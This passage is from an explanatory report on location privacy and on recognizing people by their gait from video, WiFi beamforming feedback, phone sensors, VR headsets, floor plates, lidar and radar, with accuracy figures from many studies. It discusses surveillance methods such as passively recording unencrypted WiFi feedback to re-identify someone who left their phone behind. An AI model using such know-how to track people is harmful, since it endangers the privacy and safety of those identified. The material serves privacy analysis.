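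Noise prevents this only if the company also limits the number of questions. With *ε* = 0.1 per answer, the average error is 10 phones, which hides the difference. But if the researcher could repeat each query 10,000 times with fresh noise, the averages would be accurate to a fraction of one phone. The company can return the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated, but an AI agent could easily reword the query in thousands of ways. A fixed total budget still works because the company doesn't have to recognize which questions are suspicious.

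Controlled access stops outsiders from copying location data or matching it against other sources at will. It also rules out open-ended research, including studies that need to see individual routes. The company can still examine everyone's trace.

### Keeping less, and keeping it on the phone

Deleting old records is simpler than any of these methods, and no model can analyze deleted records. But recent records remain exposed. In 2019, Google recorded one position every two minutes. At that rate, 18 months of history contains about 390,000 positions and three months about 65,000. Three months is still far more than anyone needs to find a person's home and workplace. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that the company has already sold.

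Deleting location data after a short time is most useful against someone who later tries to find out where a person was on a particular date. The company can then no longer study changes over years, and users lose their own records.

In December 2023, Google announced that it would move Location History, which it renamed Timeline, from its servers to users' phones. It also cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. Users could still keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google couldn't read it.

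Google used to store location histories together, so it could search them for everyone who had been near a certain building, which is why police sent it geofence warrants. Now that the histories are on separate phones, a thief, an employee or someone with a court order can no longer get them all at once from Google. A better AI model doesn't weaken this protection, because an attacker has no central file to run it on. Someone who can unlock a phone can still see its history.

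Google also gave up the records it would need to produce counts like those in its Community Mobility Reports, which it built from the histories of users who had turned the feature on. Phones could send noisy reports instead, but noise added on each phone has to be much heavier than noise added to a central total.

Andrés and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a server answer a phone's question about a location without learning which location it is. In 2012 these methods were too demanding for phones, and they required the provider to encrypt its data, which ruled out existing services such as Google Maps.

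On-device storage covers only the copy that one company used to keep. Even if a user keeps their whole Timeline on their phone, the phone network still logs the masts it connects to, and other apps, such as a weather app, could send the same movements to advertisers. *Developers* (Cohen and Budington, 2026), an investigation for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, examined the ready-made code that app developers add to show adverts. Several suppliers of this code publicly acknowledge that it collects and shares location by default once the user gives the app access to it. Developers who overlook the setting may be sharing their users' locations without knowing it.

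## Recognizing people from video of their walk

People can recognize friends from the movement of a few points on their bodies. In 1977 the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski attached reflective tape to the joints of six people who knew each other, then filmed them walking so that only moving points of light were visible. Viewers from the group later named the right walker 38% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They couldn't see faces, clothes or outlines, though the points did reveal something of each walker's build, such as the width of the shoulders and hips.

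Software can now recognize thousands of strangers from video of their walk. It uses much more than movement, so it is hard to tell how much "gait recognition" depends on gait.

### From video to embedding

The software first has to find the people in each frame and follow each of them through the video. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how FarSight, a research system that recognizes people from their face, body shape and gait, handles errors at this stage. Its main detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so a second detector checks its detections. When one person walks in front of another, the tracker can swap them, so a track meant to follow one person contains parts of two people's walks. FarSight undoes these swaps using stored image samples of everyone it is following.

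Most systems then reduce the picture to a silhouette or a skeleton. A silhouette shows the person in white on a black background, often at only 64 by 44 pixels, without colours, textures or a face. A skeleton contains only the positions of the joints, typically 17. Clothes distort a skeleton less than a silhouette, but a skeleton doesn't show how heavily built someone is.

Next, a neural network turns the sequence into an embedding. GaitBase, a standard system introduced in *OpenGait* (2022), computes a grid of features for each silhouette and keeps the highest value at each grid position across the sequence. It then cuts the grid into horizontal strips and turns each strip into a list of numbers, so it can compare legs with legs and shoulders with shoulders.

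Keeping only the highest values discards the order of the frames. Shuffling them would produce the same embedding, so GaitBase can't directly measure the rhythm of a walk. It recognizes people by their body shape and the postures they pass through. Newer networks such as DeepGaitV2 also combine neighbouring frames, which captures some of the movement.

Finally, the software ranks the people in the gallery by how close their embeddings are to the probe's. Researchers usually report Rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes for which the closest match is the right person. For Rank-20 accuracy, the right person only has to be among the 20 closest.

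### How the network learns who is who

Networks learn to make useful embeddings from triplets of recordings. Each triplet has an anchor *a*, a positive *p* showing the same person, and a negative *n* showing someone else. If *d* is the distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

*L* = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

The margin *m* sets how much further away the stranger's recording has to be than the same person's other recording. Suppose *m* is 1 and each embedding has two numbers. A woman's ordinary recording is at (2, 3), a recording of her in a long coat is at (2, 7), and a stranger's is at (5, 3). Her two recordings are 4 apart, but the stranger's is only 3 from her ordinary one, so the loss is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2.

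Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. If the recording with the coat moves to (2, 4) and the stranger's moves to (7, 3), the distances become 1 and 5. The sum is 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, so the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer changes the network.

A small batch of recordings supplies many triplets. *SilLang* (2026) trains on 32 people at a time, with 4 recordings of each. Any of the 128 recordings can be the anchor, with 3 possible positives and 124 possible negatives, which makes 47,616 triplets. Most systems also use a second loss, cross-entropy, which rewards the network for identifying which training subject a recording shows. After training, the network can compare recordings of people who weren't in the training data.

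The network learns to ignore only the differences that its training data contain. If nobody in the data ever changes clothes, a coat is a reliable sign of identity, and using it reduces the loss. Distance poses a similar problem for FarSight, which has to match blurry figures to clear recordings. Liu and colleagues trained it on triplets in which the anchor is always a close-range recording and the positive and negative are long-range ones.

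### Replacing silhouettes with a general vision model

Researchers chose silhouettes and skeletons because they expected them to preserve gait and remove distractions. BigGait, which FarSight uses to recognize gait, instead starts from colour video and learns during training which features are useful. It relies on DINOv2, a vision model trained on a large, varied collection of images and not designed for gait.

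As Liu and colleagues explain, BigGait resizes each image of a person to 448 by 224 pixels, and DINOv2 divides it into 512 square patches. BigGait takes DINOv2's descriptions of the patches from four stages of processing. These descriptions range from simple visual detail to more abstract content. One small component then separates the person from the background. A second extracts features of their appearance, and a third smooths away fine detail, such as the pattern on a shirt, to leave something like a skeleton. BigGait combines the second and third components' outputs and passes them to an improved version of GaitBase.

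The smoothing makes it harder to rely on fabric patterns, but colour video also shows hair, build, the cut of a jacket and sometimes a face. The appearance component can pass on any of these if they help to tell people apart during training.

Gait recognition can work much better with colour video than with silhouettes. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) compares systems on CCGR-MINI, a dataset of 970 people filmed from 33 angles. The best system using silhouettes scored 53.3%, while BigGait, which uses colour video, scored 88.0%.

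Some of this advantage probably comes from clothing. Ye and colleagues also took systems trained on CCGR-MINI and tested them on three other datasets, with these results:

| What changed between recordings | Dataset | DeepGaitV2 (silhouettes) | BigGait (colour video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | CCPG | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| Whole outfit | CCPG | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Coat added | CASIA-B* | 36.6% | 58.4% |
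| Clothing | SUSTech1K | 32.1% | 71.9% |

On CCPG, BigGait was more accurate than DeepGaitV2 when people changed only their bags, but not when they changed their whole outfits, as would be expected if BigGait had been recognizing their clothes. On the other two datasets it stayed well ahead despite the changes, so it must also use something more lasting, possibly build, hair or faces, though the scores don't show which. This matters to anyone who hopes to avoid recognition by walking differently, since that wouldn't change their build or hair.

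### Progress on one benchmark

GREW is one of the largest public tests of gait recognition. It contains recordings of 26,345 people from 882 cameras in public areas, and 6,000 of those people are in the test set. The search is closed-set, meaning that every person being searched for is known to be among the recordings searched.

| Method | Year | Input | Rank-1 accuracy on GREW |
|---|---|---|---|
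| GaitSet | 2019 | Silhouettes | 46.3% |
| GaitBase | 2023 | Silhouettes | 60.1% |
| VPNet | 2024 | Silhouettes | 80.0% |
| SkeletonGait++ | 2024 | Silhouettes and skeletons | 85.8% |
| SilLang | 2026 | Silhouettes | 81.2% |

SilLang's 81.2% appears to be the best result for a method first published in 2026, but two 2024 methods have scored higher. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists SkeletonGait++ at 85.8%, and a large version of GLGait reached 82.8%.

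Progress with silhouettes alone has almost stopped. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports 81.2%, and *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 81.0%. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) report 81.2% with another design in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*. They suggest that silhouette methods are close to their limit on GREW, partly because the software that extracts the silhouettes makes mistakes. The higher score with skeletons fits this explanation, since a second kind of input can make up for a badly cut outline.

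Language models have helped only a little so far. SilLang converts each silhouette into codes whose statistics resemble those of text, then feeds them to a language model that was not trained on gait. This raised DeepGaitV2's score on GREW from 77.7% to 80.6%, and SilLang reached 81.2% with GLGait in place of DeepGaitV2. These comparisons don't include BigGait, so they may understate what current systems could do with colour video.

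Small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because papers sometimes report different scores for the same older method. For example, Lin and colleagues report a score of 33.5% on GREW for the skeleton method GaitGraph2, while Huang and colleagues report 64.8%.

Recognizing people in GREW may also be easier than in a search lasting weeks. Its cameras recorded about 3,500 hours of video, or four hours per camera, so many people probably wore the same clothes in all their recordings.

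### Why scores on different datasets cannot be compared

GaitSet's scores vary widely across datasets. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 95.0% for ordinary walking on CASIA-B, a laboratory dataset, 46.3% on GREW, 36.7% on Gait3D, which comes from cameras in a supermarket, and 13.8% on CCGR-MINI.

The number of people doesn't explain all of this, because CCGR-MINI has 399 people in its test set and GREW has 6,000. The tests also differ in camera angles, clothing, image quality and the number of recordings of each person in the gallery. In Gait3D, one recording of each person is the probe and the rest go into the gallery, about five per person on average, while other tests allow only one.

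Scoring rules can change a method's score even within one dataset. CCPG has two sets of rules. When people changed their whole outfit, a method called Origins, which Huang and colleagues first presented in 2025, scored 84.3% under one set and 93.4% under the other.

One of the highest recent scores comes from HID 2025, the international competition on Human Identification at a Distance. The winning team, from Fujitsu, correctly identified 94.2% of 859 people (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Human Identification at a Distance*). Teams had one reference recording of each person, and the test recording could differ from it in clothing, camera angle or carried objects. The organizers supplied no training data and ran the leading teams' code themselves to confirm the results.

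The winners had advantages that a station camera's operator might lack. They trained on several public datasets and on 72 videos of each of 1,006 other people, then adapted the system to the competition's gallery. They also combined several models by voting. Another team adjusted its answers with a method that limits how many probes can match the same person. This works well when everyone appears exactly once, unlike in a station, where some people walk past ten times and most people in the gallery never appear.

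HID 2025 published only overall scores, which don't show how much harder the task was when people had changed clothes. SUSTech1K, a separate dataset, gives results by condition. On that dataset, Origins identified 91.4% of people walking normally, 64.8% of those in different clothes, and 29.6% of those filmed at night.

Newer systems reduce both problems. *MHRGait* (2026) adds estimates of the body's 3D movement to the silhouettes that DeepGaitV2 uses. On SUSTech1K, this raised accuracy by 18.4 percentage points after a change of clothes and by 28.4 points at night. Silhouette methods usually score below 30% at night, so the second gain would bring accuracy above 55%. This gain also suggests that much of the failure at night comes from badly extracted outlines, and that the video still contains usable information about the walk.

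Accuracy can fall even further when a system moves to new cameras and new people. Ye and colleagues' own system, IDWorld, predicts how a person would look in a plain grey outfit, from the side or from behind, and then compares people under the same conditions. It identified 92.3% of the people in CCPG who had changed their whole outfit when it was trained on CCPG, but only 39.4% when it was trained on CCGR-MINI, still the best result in the comparison. Lin and colleagues found a similar drop, with their system scoring 81.6% on Gait3D after training there, but 26.3% after training on SUSTech1K. An operator could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by collecting labelled recordings from its own cameras.

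### Searching for someone who may not be there

All the scores above assume that the person is in the gallery. For open-set searches, in which the person may be missing, researchers measure two kinds of error. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers people outside the gallery:

FPIR = (their searches that return any match) ÷ (all their searches)

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) covers people in the gallery:

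FNIR = (their searches that don't return the right person) ÷ (all their searches)

Both rates depend on the threshold, so neither means much without the other. Researchers often report FNIR at the threshold where FPIR is 1%.

Liu and colleagues measured both for FarSight using data from BRIAR, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The gallery came from clear indoor recordings, and the probes came from drones and from outdoor cameras up to 1,000 metres away, often through air that blurred the image. The 424 test subjects were split between two galleries, each with about 670 other people, so each search covered roughly 880 people.

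| What FarSight used | Rank-20, face visible | Missed at 1% FPIR, face visible | Rank-20, face not usable | Missed at 1% FPIR, face not usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 95.5% | 44.9% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

Gait was by far the best single source for making a shortlist. When the face was visible, gait recognition ranked the right person in the top 20 of about 880 people in 93.2% of searches. But it missed 75.9% of people when the threshold was high enough to limit false positives to 1%, because the right person's score, though usually near the top, was not clearly higher than some strangers' scores. Face recognition was less reliable for making shortlists, but its matches were more often decisive.

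When the face was not usable, adding face and body shape to gait hardly improved the shortlist, from 90.6% to 91.0%, but it reduced misses from 78.3% to 69.3%. When FarSight combines the three sources, it gives the face less weight if it estimates that the face images are poor.

The gait results here come from BigGait, which receives colour images of the whole person, so some of its accuracy may come from build, hair or clothing. Its training recordings included changes of clothes, which should have made it less dependent on clothing.

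Even so, recognition at long range improved quickly. *FarSight* (Liu, Ashbaugh and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version that recognized gait by following a person's joints. On the same test with the face visible, that version put the right person in the top 20 in only 49.5% of searches by gait and missed 96.7% at 1% FPIR. Liu and colleagues credit most of the improvement since then to BigGait. They also trained the gait software on simulated searches in which some people were missing from the gallery, but this reduced misses only from 79.7% to 77.4% in a test on an earlier part of the BRIAR data.

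The US standards agency NIST tested FarSight separately in its 2025 evaluation of face recognition in video. According to Liu and colleagues, FarSight missed 32% of people at 1% FPIR. Another BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The gallery held one frontal photograph of each person. A photograph doesn't show how someone walks, so these results are good evidence about recognizing faces at a distance but probably weak evidence about gait. They also can't be compared with the 44.9% in the table, because the galleries were different.

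### Why most alerts can be false

A system with low error rates can still raise mostly false alerts if few of the people it films are in the gallery. Suppose 10,000 people walk through a station, 10 of them are in the gallery, and the system has an FPIR of 1% and an FNIR of 20%. It correctly recognizes 8 of the 10, but it also raises false alerts for 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. Only 8 of the roughly 108 alerts, or about 7%, are correct.

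| | Enrolled | Not enrolled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| No alert | 2 | about 9,890 | about 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

FarSight's miss rates on BRIAR would make this worse. With gait alone, it would find two or three of the 10 people, and about 1 alert in 42 would be right. With all three sources and a visible face, it would find five or six, and about 1 alert in 19 would be right. A station camera films people from much closer than 1,000 metres, so its miss rate might be far lower, but even a system that missed no one would raise 10 true alerts and about 100 false ones.

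FPIR would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alerts to be right while the system still finds 8 of the 10. The operator could lower FPIR that far by raising the threshold, but would then miss more of the people it was looking for. Enrolling more people would push FPIR up again.

Using several cameras can help or hurt. If the operator acts on an alert from any of ten cameras, and the errors are independent, a stranger who walks past all ten has a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one alert. If the operator acts only when two cameras both flag the same person, the same rates would give about 6 true alerts and 1 false one. In practice the errors are not independent, because someone who resembles an enrolled person on one camera will probably resemble them on the next.

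Gait recognition is better suited to investigations where police already have a recording and a limited group of suspects. A system like FarSight could narrow 880 people to 20, and detectives could check those 20 against other evidence, such as whose phone was on the street at the time. But if the person in the recording isn't among the 880, all 20 people on the shortlist will be false matches.

### Who uses gait recognition

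The best-known deployment of automated gait recognition is in China. In November 2018 the Associated Press reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using software from Watrix, a Chinese company. Watrix said that the software could recognize people from up to 50 metres away, even with their faces covered, and that it was 94% accurate. It couldn't yet identify people live. Users had to upload a video, and the software took about ten minutes to search an hour of footage.

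The 94% was Watrix's own figure, and it means little without the number of people in the gallery, the conditions, and the rate of false alerts. GaitSet, published at about the same time, scored 95.0% in a laboratory but later less than half that on GREW. Even if Watrix measured its figure honestly, its product could have performed much worse on a street.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Watrix's product. HID 2025 doesn't provide one, although Watrix sponsored the competition and supplied the software that extracted the silhouettes, and one of its researchers co-wrote the report. The 94.2% belongs to Fujitsu's entry and is unrelated to Watrix's 94%. The two commercial systems in NIST's 2025 results were in a test of face recognition. Police may have used gait software successfully in particular cases, but without published error rates outsiders can't tell how many wrong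 people it also suggested.

Courts have mostly dealt with human experts who compare two recordings by eye. In Britain these experts have often been podiatrists, who treat feet and study how people walk. An expert might note that the suspect and the person in the security footage both turn out the left foot and swing one arm less than the other. In *R v Otway* (2011), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales upheld a murder conviction after a trial in which a podiatrist had given such evidence.

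The software's accuracy can't be used to judge the accuracy of these experts, who look for different features and work without a gallery. In a 2017 guide for judges, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh called the scientific support for expert evidence on gait extremely limited and found no reliable database of how common particular features of gait are. An expert who sees the same turned-out foot in both recordings therefore can't say whether one person in ten walks like that or one in ten thousand.

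## Recognizing people from WiFi, phones, headsets and floors

Sensors other than cameras can also record how someone walks. Researchers have recognized people from WiFi signals, phone motion sensors, virtual reality headsets, the force of footsteps, lasers and radar. Most of these sensors don't record faces, and some work on people who carry no device.

### How a body changes a WiFi signal

A WiFi signal reaches a receiver along many paths at once. Part of it travels straight there, and other parts bounce off walls, furniture and people. If path *n* has strength *a*ₙ and delay *τ*ₙ, the receiver gets the transmitted signal multiplied by

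*H*(*f*) = Σ *a*ₙ *e*^(−2π*i* *f* *τ*ₙ)

where *f* is the frequency. The paths can reinforce each other or cancel each other out. At 6 GHz the wavelength is about 5 cm, so a leg movement that changes the length of one path by 2.5 cm can turn reinforcement into cancellation. Someone walking through the room therefore makes *H* fluctuate rapidly, in a way that depends on their build and on how their limbs move.

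WiFi devices already measure *H* on each of many narrow frequency bands, called subcarriers, to correct transmission errors. These measurements are called channel state information (CSI). Most research on WiFi identification has used CSI, but network chips normally don't give software access to it. Reading it requires modified firmware, which exists for only a few chip models.

WiFi 5 added a source that is easier to read. It lets a router with several antennas steer its signal towards a device, which is called beamforming, but the router first has to learn how its signals arrive there. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, describe the exchange. The router sends a known test signal, and the device measures *H* for each subcarrier and splits it into three matrices:

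*H* = *U* *S* *V*†

The router uses the columns of *V* to weight its antennas. The device keeps only the columns the router needs, compresses them into a short list of angles and sends those back as beamforming feedback.

Under the WiFi standard, devices send this feedback unencrypted. It contains technical measurements, not the user's messages, which may be why the standard's designers didn't protect it. Encrypting it now would require changing the standard and might make some existing devices incompatible.

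Anyone within range can therefore record the feedback with an ordinary WiFi card, without the network password and without transmitting anything. One listener picks up the reports from every connected device, and each report describes a different path through the room.

### The BFId experiment

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, were the first to test whether this feedback can identify people. They recorded 197 people, mostly young adults, walking one at a time through a room at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Because of technical failures, they got usable feedback from only 161.

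Each person walked normally through the room about 40 times. A walk took around four seconds and produced about 40 reports, each containing 740 numbers (10 angles for each of 74 groups of subcarriers). The researchers fed the reports to an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network that reads them in order and updates an internal memory after each one, so it can learn how the signal changes over a walk. The researchers also gave it the time since the previous report, because people walk at different speeds and the reports don't arrive at regular intervals.

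At the end of a walk, the network computes a score *z*ᵢ for each person it was trained on and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(person *i*) = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) ÷ Σ *e*^(*z*ⱼ)

Training adjusts the network to give the right person a higher probability. The researchers used 80% of the walks for training and the rest for testing. The network identified the right person in 99.5% of the test walks, making about six mistakes in 1,260. When they trained it on only 20% of the walks, or about eight per person, it was still right more than 90% of the time.

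The same kind of network did worse with CSI. On 170 people, it scored 84.3% in the paper's comparison table but 82.4% in the text. This is surprising because devices calculate the feedback from CSI, discarding some of the information in the process. Todt and colleagues suggest that this compression removes noise. *Path to Diversity* (2026), an introduction to WiFi sensing, also finds feedback steadier than raw CSI.

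However, the comparison doesn't show that CSI is a poorer source in general. The researchers used CSI reports covering only 53 subcarriers and left out others that covered 2,025, and an older method designed for CSI beat their network on the same recordings. The result is better evidence that feedback is easy to use, since the attack worked with a standard network and almost no preparation of the data.

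### Other walking styles and viewpoints

The researchers had trained the network only on normal walking. They then tested it on people who wore a backpack, carried a crate of bottles, walked fast or went through a turnstile. With feedback, it still identified people reliably, though somewhat less well when they walked fast or used the turnstile. With CSI, accuracy fell to 50–60% for the backpack and crate and to about 10% for fast walking and the turnstile.

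They also recorded from four positions at once, including one in the next room. When the training and test recordings came from the same position, accuracy was similar at all four and only slightly lower in the next room.

Accuracy fell sharply when the equipment was in a different position for testing than for training. A network trained on the first position was right less than 5% of the time on any other. The second and third positions were in the same spot, one at hip height and the other 2.1 metres above the floor. A network trained on the lower one was right only a little over 25% of the time on the higher one. An attacker might therefore need new training recordings of everyone if someone moves the router or puts a laptop on a different shelf.

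CSI systems also become less accurate in a new room. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset in which up to five of six known people were in a room together. The system identified exactly who was present in about 95% of recordings when trained in the same room, but in only 14% to 28% when trained in two other rooms. With 376 labelled recordings from the new room, accuracy recovered to between 82% and 93%.

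### Would it work in a café or across a city?

BFId can recognize someone only after an attacker has recorded them while knowing who they are. Todt and colleagues suggest using the person's phone to identify them during that recording. Suppose a customer connects to a café's WiFi every morning. An attacker can label the recorded walks with the phone's hardware address, then recognize the customer on a day when they have left the phone at home to attend a protest. The attacker wouldn't have a name, but could link that visit to the earlier ones.

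This is plausible for a small place with regular customers. The 99.5% is much weaker evidence for identifying people across a whole city, partly because the search was closed-set. The network's probabilities always add up to 100% across the people it was trained on, so it would match every stranger who entered the café to one of the regulars.

Bhatia and colleagues found that rejecting low-confidence matches works only moderately well for screening out strangers with CSI. They trained a system on 123 people and added 31 strangers to the test. The system's confidence separated known people from strangers with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. A review of WiFi biometrics by de Oliveira Braga, dos Santos Rocha and colleagues (2025) found that researchers usually report overall accuracy and seldom report how often a system accepts the wrong person.

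BFId also didn't test whether people could still be recognized weeks later, and it lists long-term reliability as an open question. Each participant took part for at most an hour, so the training and test walks were close together and the person was presumably wearing the same clothes and shoes. The researchers had also asked people to avoid baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels.

A short study can also overstate accuracy if the network recognizes the recording session instead of the person. *FuseFi* (2025) warns that the two can be hard to separate in WiFi data because interference and device placement vary between sessions. Todt and colleagues checked for this by giving their network recordings of the empty room made before each participant arrived. With two guesses at which participants came just before or after, the network was right 2.3% of the time, not far above chance. This result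 makes it unlikely that the network was recognizing the state of the room, but doesn't rule out that the network relied on what people were wearing that day.

The main dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used shows signs of a session effect. Its 154 participants mostly sat or stood still in a small room, with the WiFi devices about a metre away. The system identified 84.9% of them from a minute of CSI, so WiFi can pick up more than gait, perhaps body shape and breathing. But when it misidentified someone from a six-second recording, it chose the person with the next or previous participant number 62% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. If the numbers follow the order of recording, the system was partly recognizing when each recording was made.

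Feedback in ordinary networks is also sparse and irregular, according to *Path to Diversity*, whereas the BFId researchers sent heavy traffic to every device to get about ten feedback reports a second. Accuracy hardly fell when they removed reports at even intervals, so an attacker may manage with fewer. But a real network might send none during the four seconds in which someone walks past.

Identifying people in a crowd is harder still, because their movements mix in the same signal. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2026) tested six ways of separating the signals of ten participants, who were recorded in groups of different sizes with cheap CSI sensors. The best method reached 56% accuracy and the worst 39%. The paper attributes these results more to the sensors than to the software, so better equipment might improve them.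 BFId recorded only one person at a time, and nobody appears to have tested identification from feedback in a crowd.

### Motion sensors in phones and watches

Phones and watches contain an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed along three axes, and usually a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Each step produces a peak in the readings, and the peak's height, shape and timing vary from person to person. Software cuts the readings into steps or short windows and compares them with earlier recordings, much as it does with video.

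The main weakness of recognizing gait from a phone is probably that the readings depend on where people carry it. A phone in a trouser pocket moves with the thigh, while one in a handbag moves mostly with the bag. Walking speed and the surface underfoot also matter, and *Human Gait Recognition using Deep Learning* (2023) cites separate studies of them. A watch stays in the same place on the wrist, but its readings change when the wearer pushes a pram or puts a hand in a pocket.

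An app rarely needs gait to recognize a phone it is already installed on, because it can use an account or an advertising identifier. Gait becomes useful when those identifiers change. If the owner of phone 4471 bought a new phone and created new accounts, their walk could link the two devices. A different walk could also reveal that someone else had borrowed the phone.

### Head and hand movements in virtual reality

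A virtual reality headset has to track its wearer's movements so that the picture changes when they turn their head. Most systems record the position and angle of the head and both hands at least 60 times a second.

For *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023), Nair, Guo and colleagues obtained recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time with music. The players had uploaded them to a public leaderboard to prove their scores. For each slice, the researchers summarized the player's movements in the second before and the second after, and added details of the block and the cut. They trained their software on five minutes of play per person.

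| Movement used to identify a player | Right player out of 55,541 |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.5% |
| 10 seconds | 73.2% |
| 1 minute | 92.8% |
| 100 seconds | 94.3% |

Part of this comes from body size. Headset height and arm reach supplied about 12 bits of information, enough to tell roughly 4,000 people apart. Picking one person from 55,541 takes almost 16 bits, so the software also had to use differences in how people moved. Experienced players were the easiest to identify, probably because practice had made their movements more consistent. Accuracy was over 99.5% for players with at least 100 recordings.

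The training and test recordings came from separate sessions, almost always on different days, which makes this a stronger test than BFId's. But everyone was playing the same game and reacting to the same kinds of blocks, so the result might not carry over to an office meeting in virtual reality, where people move less.

*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studied recordings of 183 people who had attended weekly classes in virtual reality for up to eight weeks, mostly for discussions and building activities. The software used only the speed and acceleration of the head and hands, so it couldn't measure height directly.

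With about five minutes of movement, the software identified people correctly 71.7% of the time when it had trained on other parts of the same sessions. Accuracy fell to 49.2% when it trained on the first six weeks and had to identify people in the last two weeks. Using two whole sessions of about 25 minutes each raised that to 77.6%.

The researchers also trained the software on one week at a time and tested it on each of the others. The chance that it ranked the right person above a randomly chosen other person fell from an estimated 86% after one week to 74% after seven. Miller and colleagues estimate that a better system might remain useful for more than 40 weeks, but that extrapolates far beyond the seven they measured. An earlier study they cite found that after 7 to 18 months, people's movements had changed and accuracy had fallen.

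The loss of accuracy between sessions also matters for WiFi. Miller and colleagues got a perfect score in their easiest test, which used five minutes from each of eight sessions that had also supplied training data. A score of 99.5% within one session, as in BFId, therefore doesn't rule out much lower accuracy a week later.

Many parties can obtain headset movement data without hacking anything. In a review of 134 papers on motion privacy, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) list the headset's maker, app developers, other users who film someone's avatar, and anyone who downloads published recordings. One published collection covers 105,000 people. Changing the avatar or username doesn't help much, because the new avatar still moves the way its owner does. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) also identifies people from outside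 the app, using the amount of data their headsets send.

### Forces on the floor

A force platform is a plate in the floor that measures how hard someone presses on it and where. Standing still, a person who weighs 70 kg presses down with about 690 newtons. While they walk, the total force rises and falls as their body speeds up and slows down vertically:

*F* = *m*(*g* + *a*)

where *m* is the person's mass, *g* is gravity and *a* is the upward acceleration of their centre of mass. The curve over one step therefore reflects weight, speed and the way the foot lands and pushes off.

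In *Modelling individual variation in human walking gait across populations and walking conditions*, Duncanson and colleagues (2024) combined four collections of such measurements from a total of 740 people. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100%, depending on which collections they used for training and testing. Footwear, speed and body mass affected the results, and their effects depended on one another.

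The best training data came from people who wore their own shoes and walked at several speeds. Models trained on these data recognized people they hadn't been trained on 89% to 99% of the time, across different groups and conditions. The models still needed an earlier recording of each person for comparison, but an operator could add someone new without retraining the model, which isn't possible with BFId.

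The obvious difficulty is a change of shoes, since a soft sole spreads out the heel's impact and a high heel moves the load forward. Training on varied footwear helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will work for a kind of shoe that wasn't in its training data. Researchers were still working on that problem in November 2026 (*On the Learnability of Footwear Robustness*). A heavy rucksack could also cause errors in a system that relies on weight, because 10 kg adds about 100 newtons to the average force.

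Force platforms are accurate laboratory instruments and cover only a step or two. The University of Adelaide, where Duncanson works, suggests airports and smart homes as possible uses, but the study doesn't show how well cheaper sensors under a carpet would work, or what happens when two people step on the same platform.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It works in daylight or darkness and produces a cloud of points that shows the shape of a body in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves, so it can also see through fog and rain, but its image of a person is much sparser.

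In *MMGait*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared these sensors on the same people. They recorded 725 volunteers walking a star-shaped route, and used 200 of them for training and the other 525 for testing. The gallery held one set of normal walks per person, and each score is an average over different viewing angles.

| Sensor and input | Normal walk | Backpack | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
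| Ordinary camera, silhouettes | 98.5% | 96.4% | 61.0% |
| Infrared camera, full image | 99.7% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| Lidar, point cloud | 97.0% | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Radar, point cloud | 39.5% | 31.6% | 28.3% |

Lidar was about as accurate as the camera in normal walking and much more accurate after a change of clothes, though it still got almost a quarter of those searches wrong. A coat changes the shape the laser measures, just as it changes a silhouette. Radar was far less accurate, mainly because it supplied too few points. It still picked the right person from 525 in 39.5% of searches, compared with 0.2% by chance, so even sparse radar data contain a good deal of identifying information.

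The researchers also searched lidar recordings for people they had recorded only on camera. They compared silhouettes from the video with depth images made from the lidar data, and found the right person 76.8% of the time in normal walking and 35.6% after a change of clothes. The same search with radar succeeded 3.6% of the time. An operator with labelled video of someone could therefore search for them in lidar data without an earlier lidar recording, although this was another closed-set test.

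### Who can notice or refuse

The tests were too different for their scores to rank these sensors. A clearer difference is how much say people have over being recorded.

| Sensor | Must the person carry or wear a device? | Can they notice the sensing? | How can they avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi feedback | No, but other devices nearby must be using the network | Almost never, since the listener only receives | Stay out of range |
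| Phone or watch | Yes | Rarely, because apps can read the sensors in the background | Remove the app or leave the device behind |
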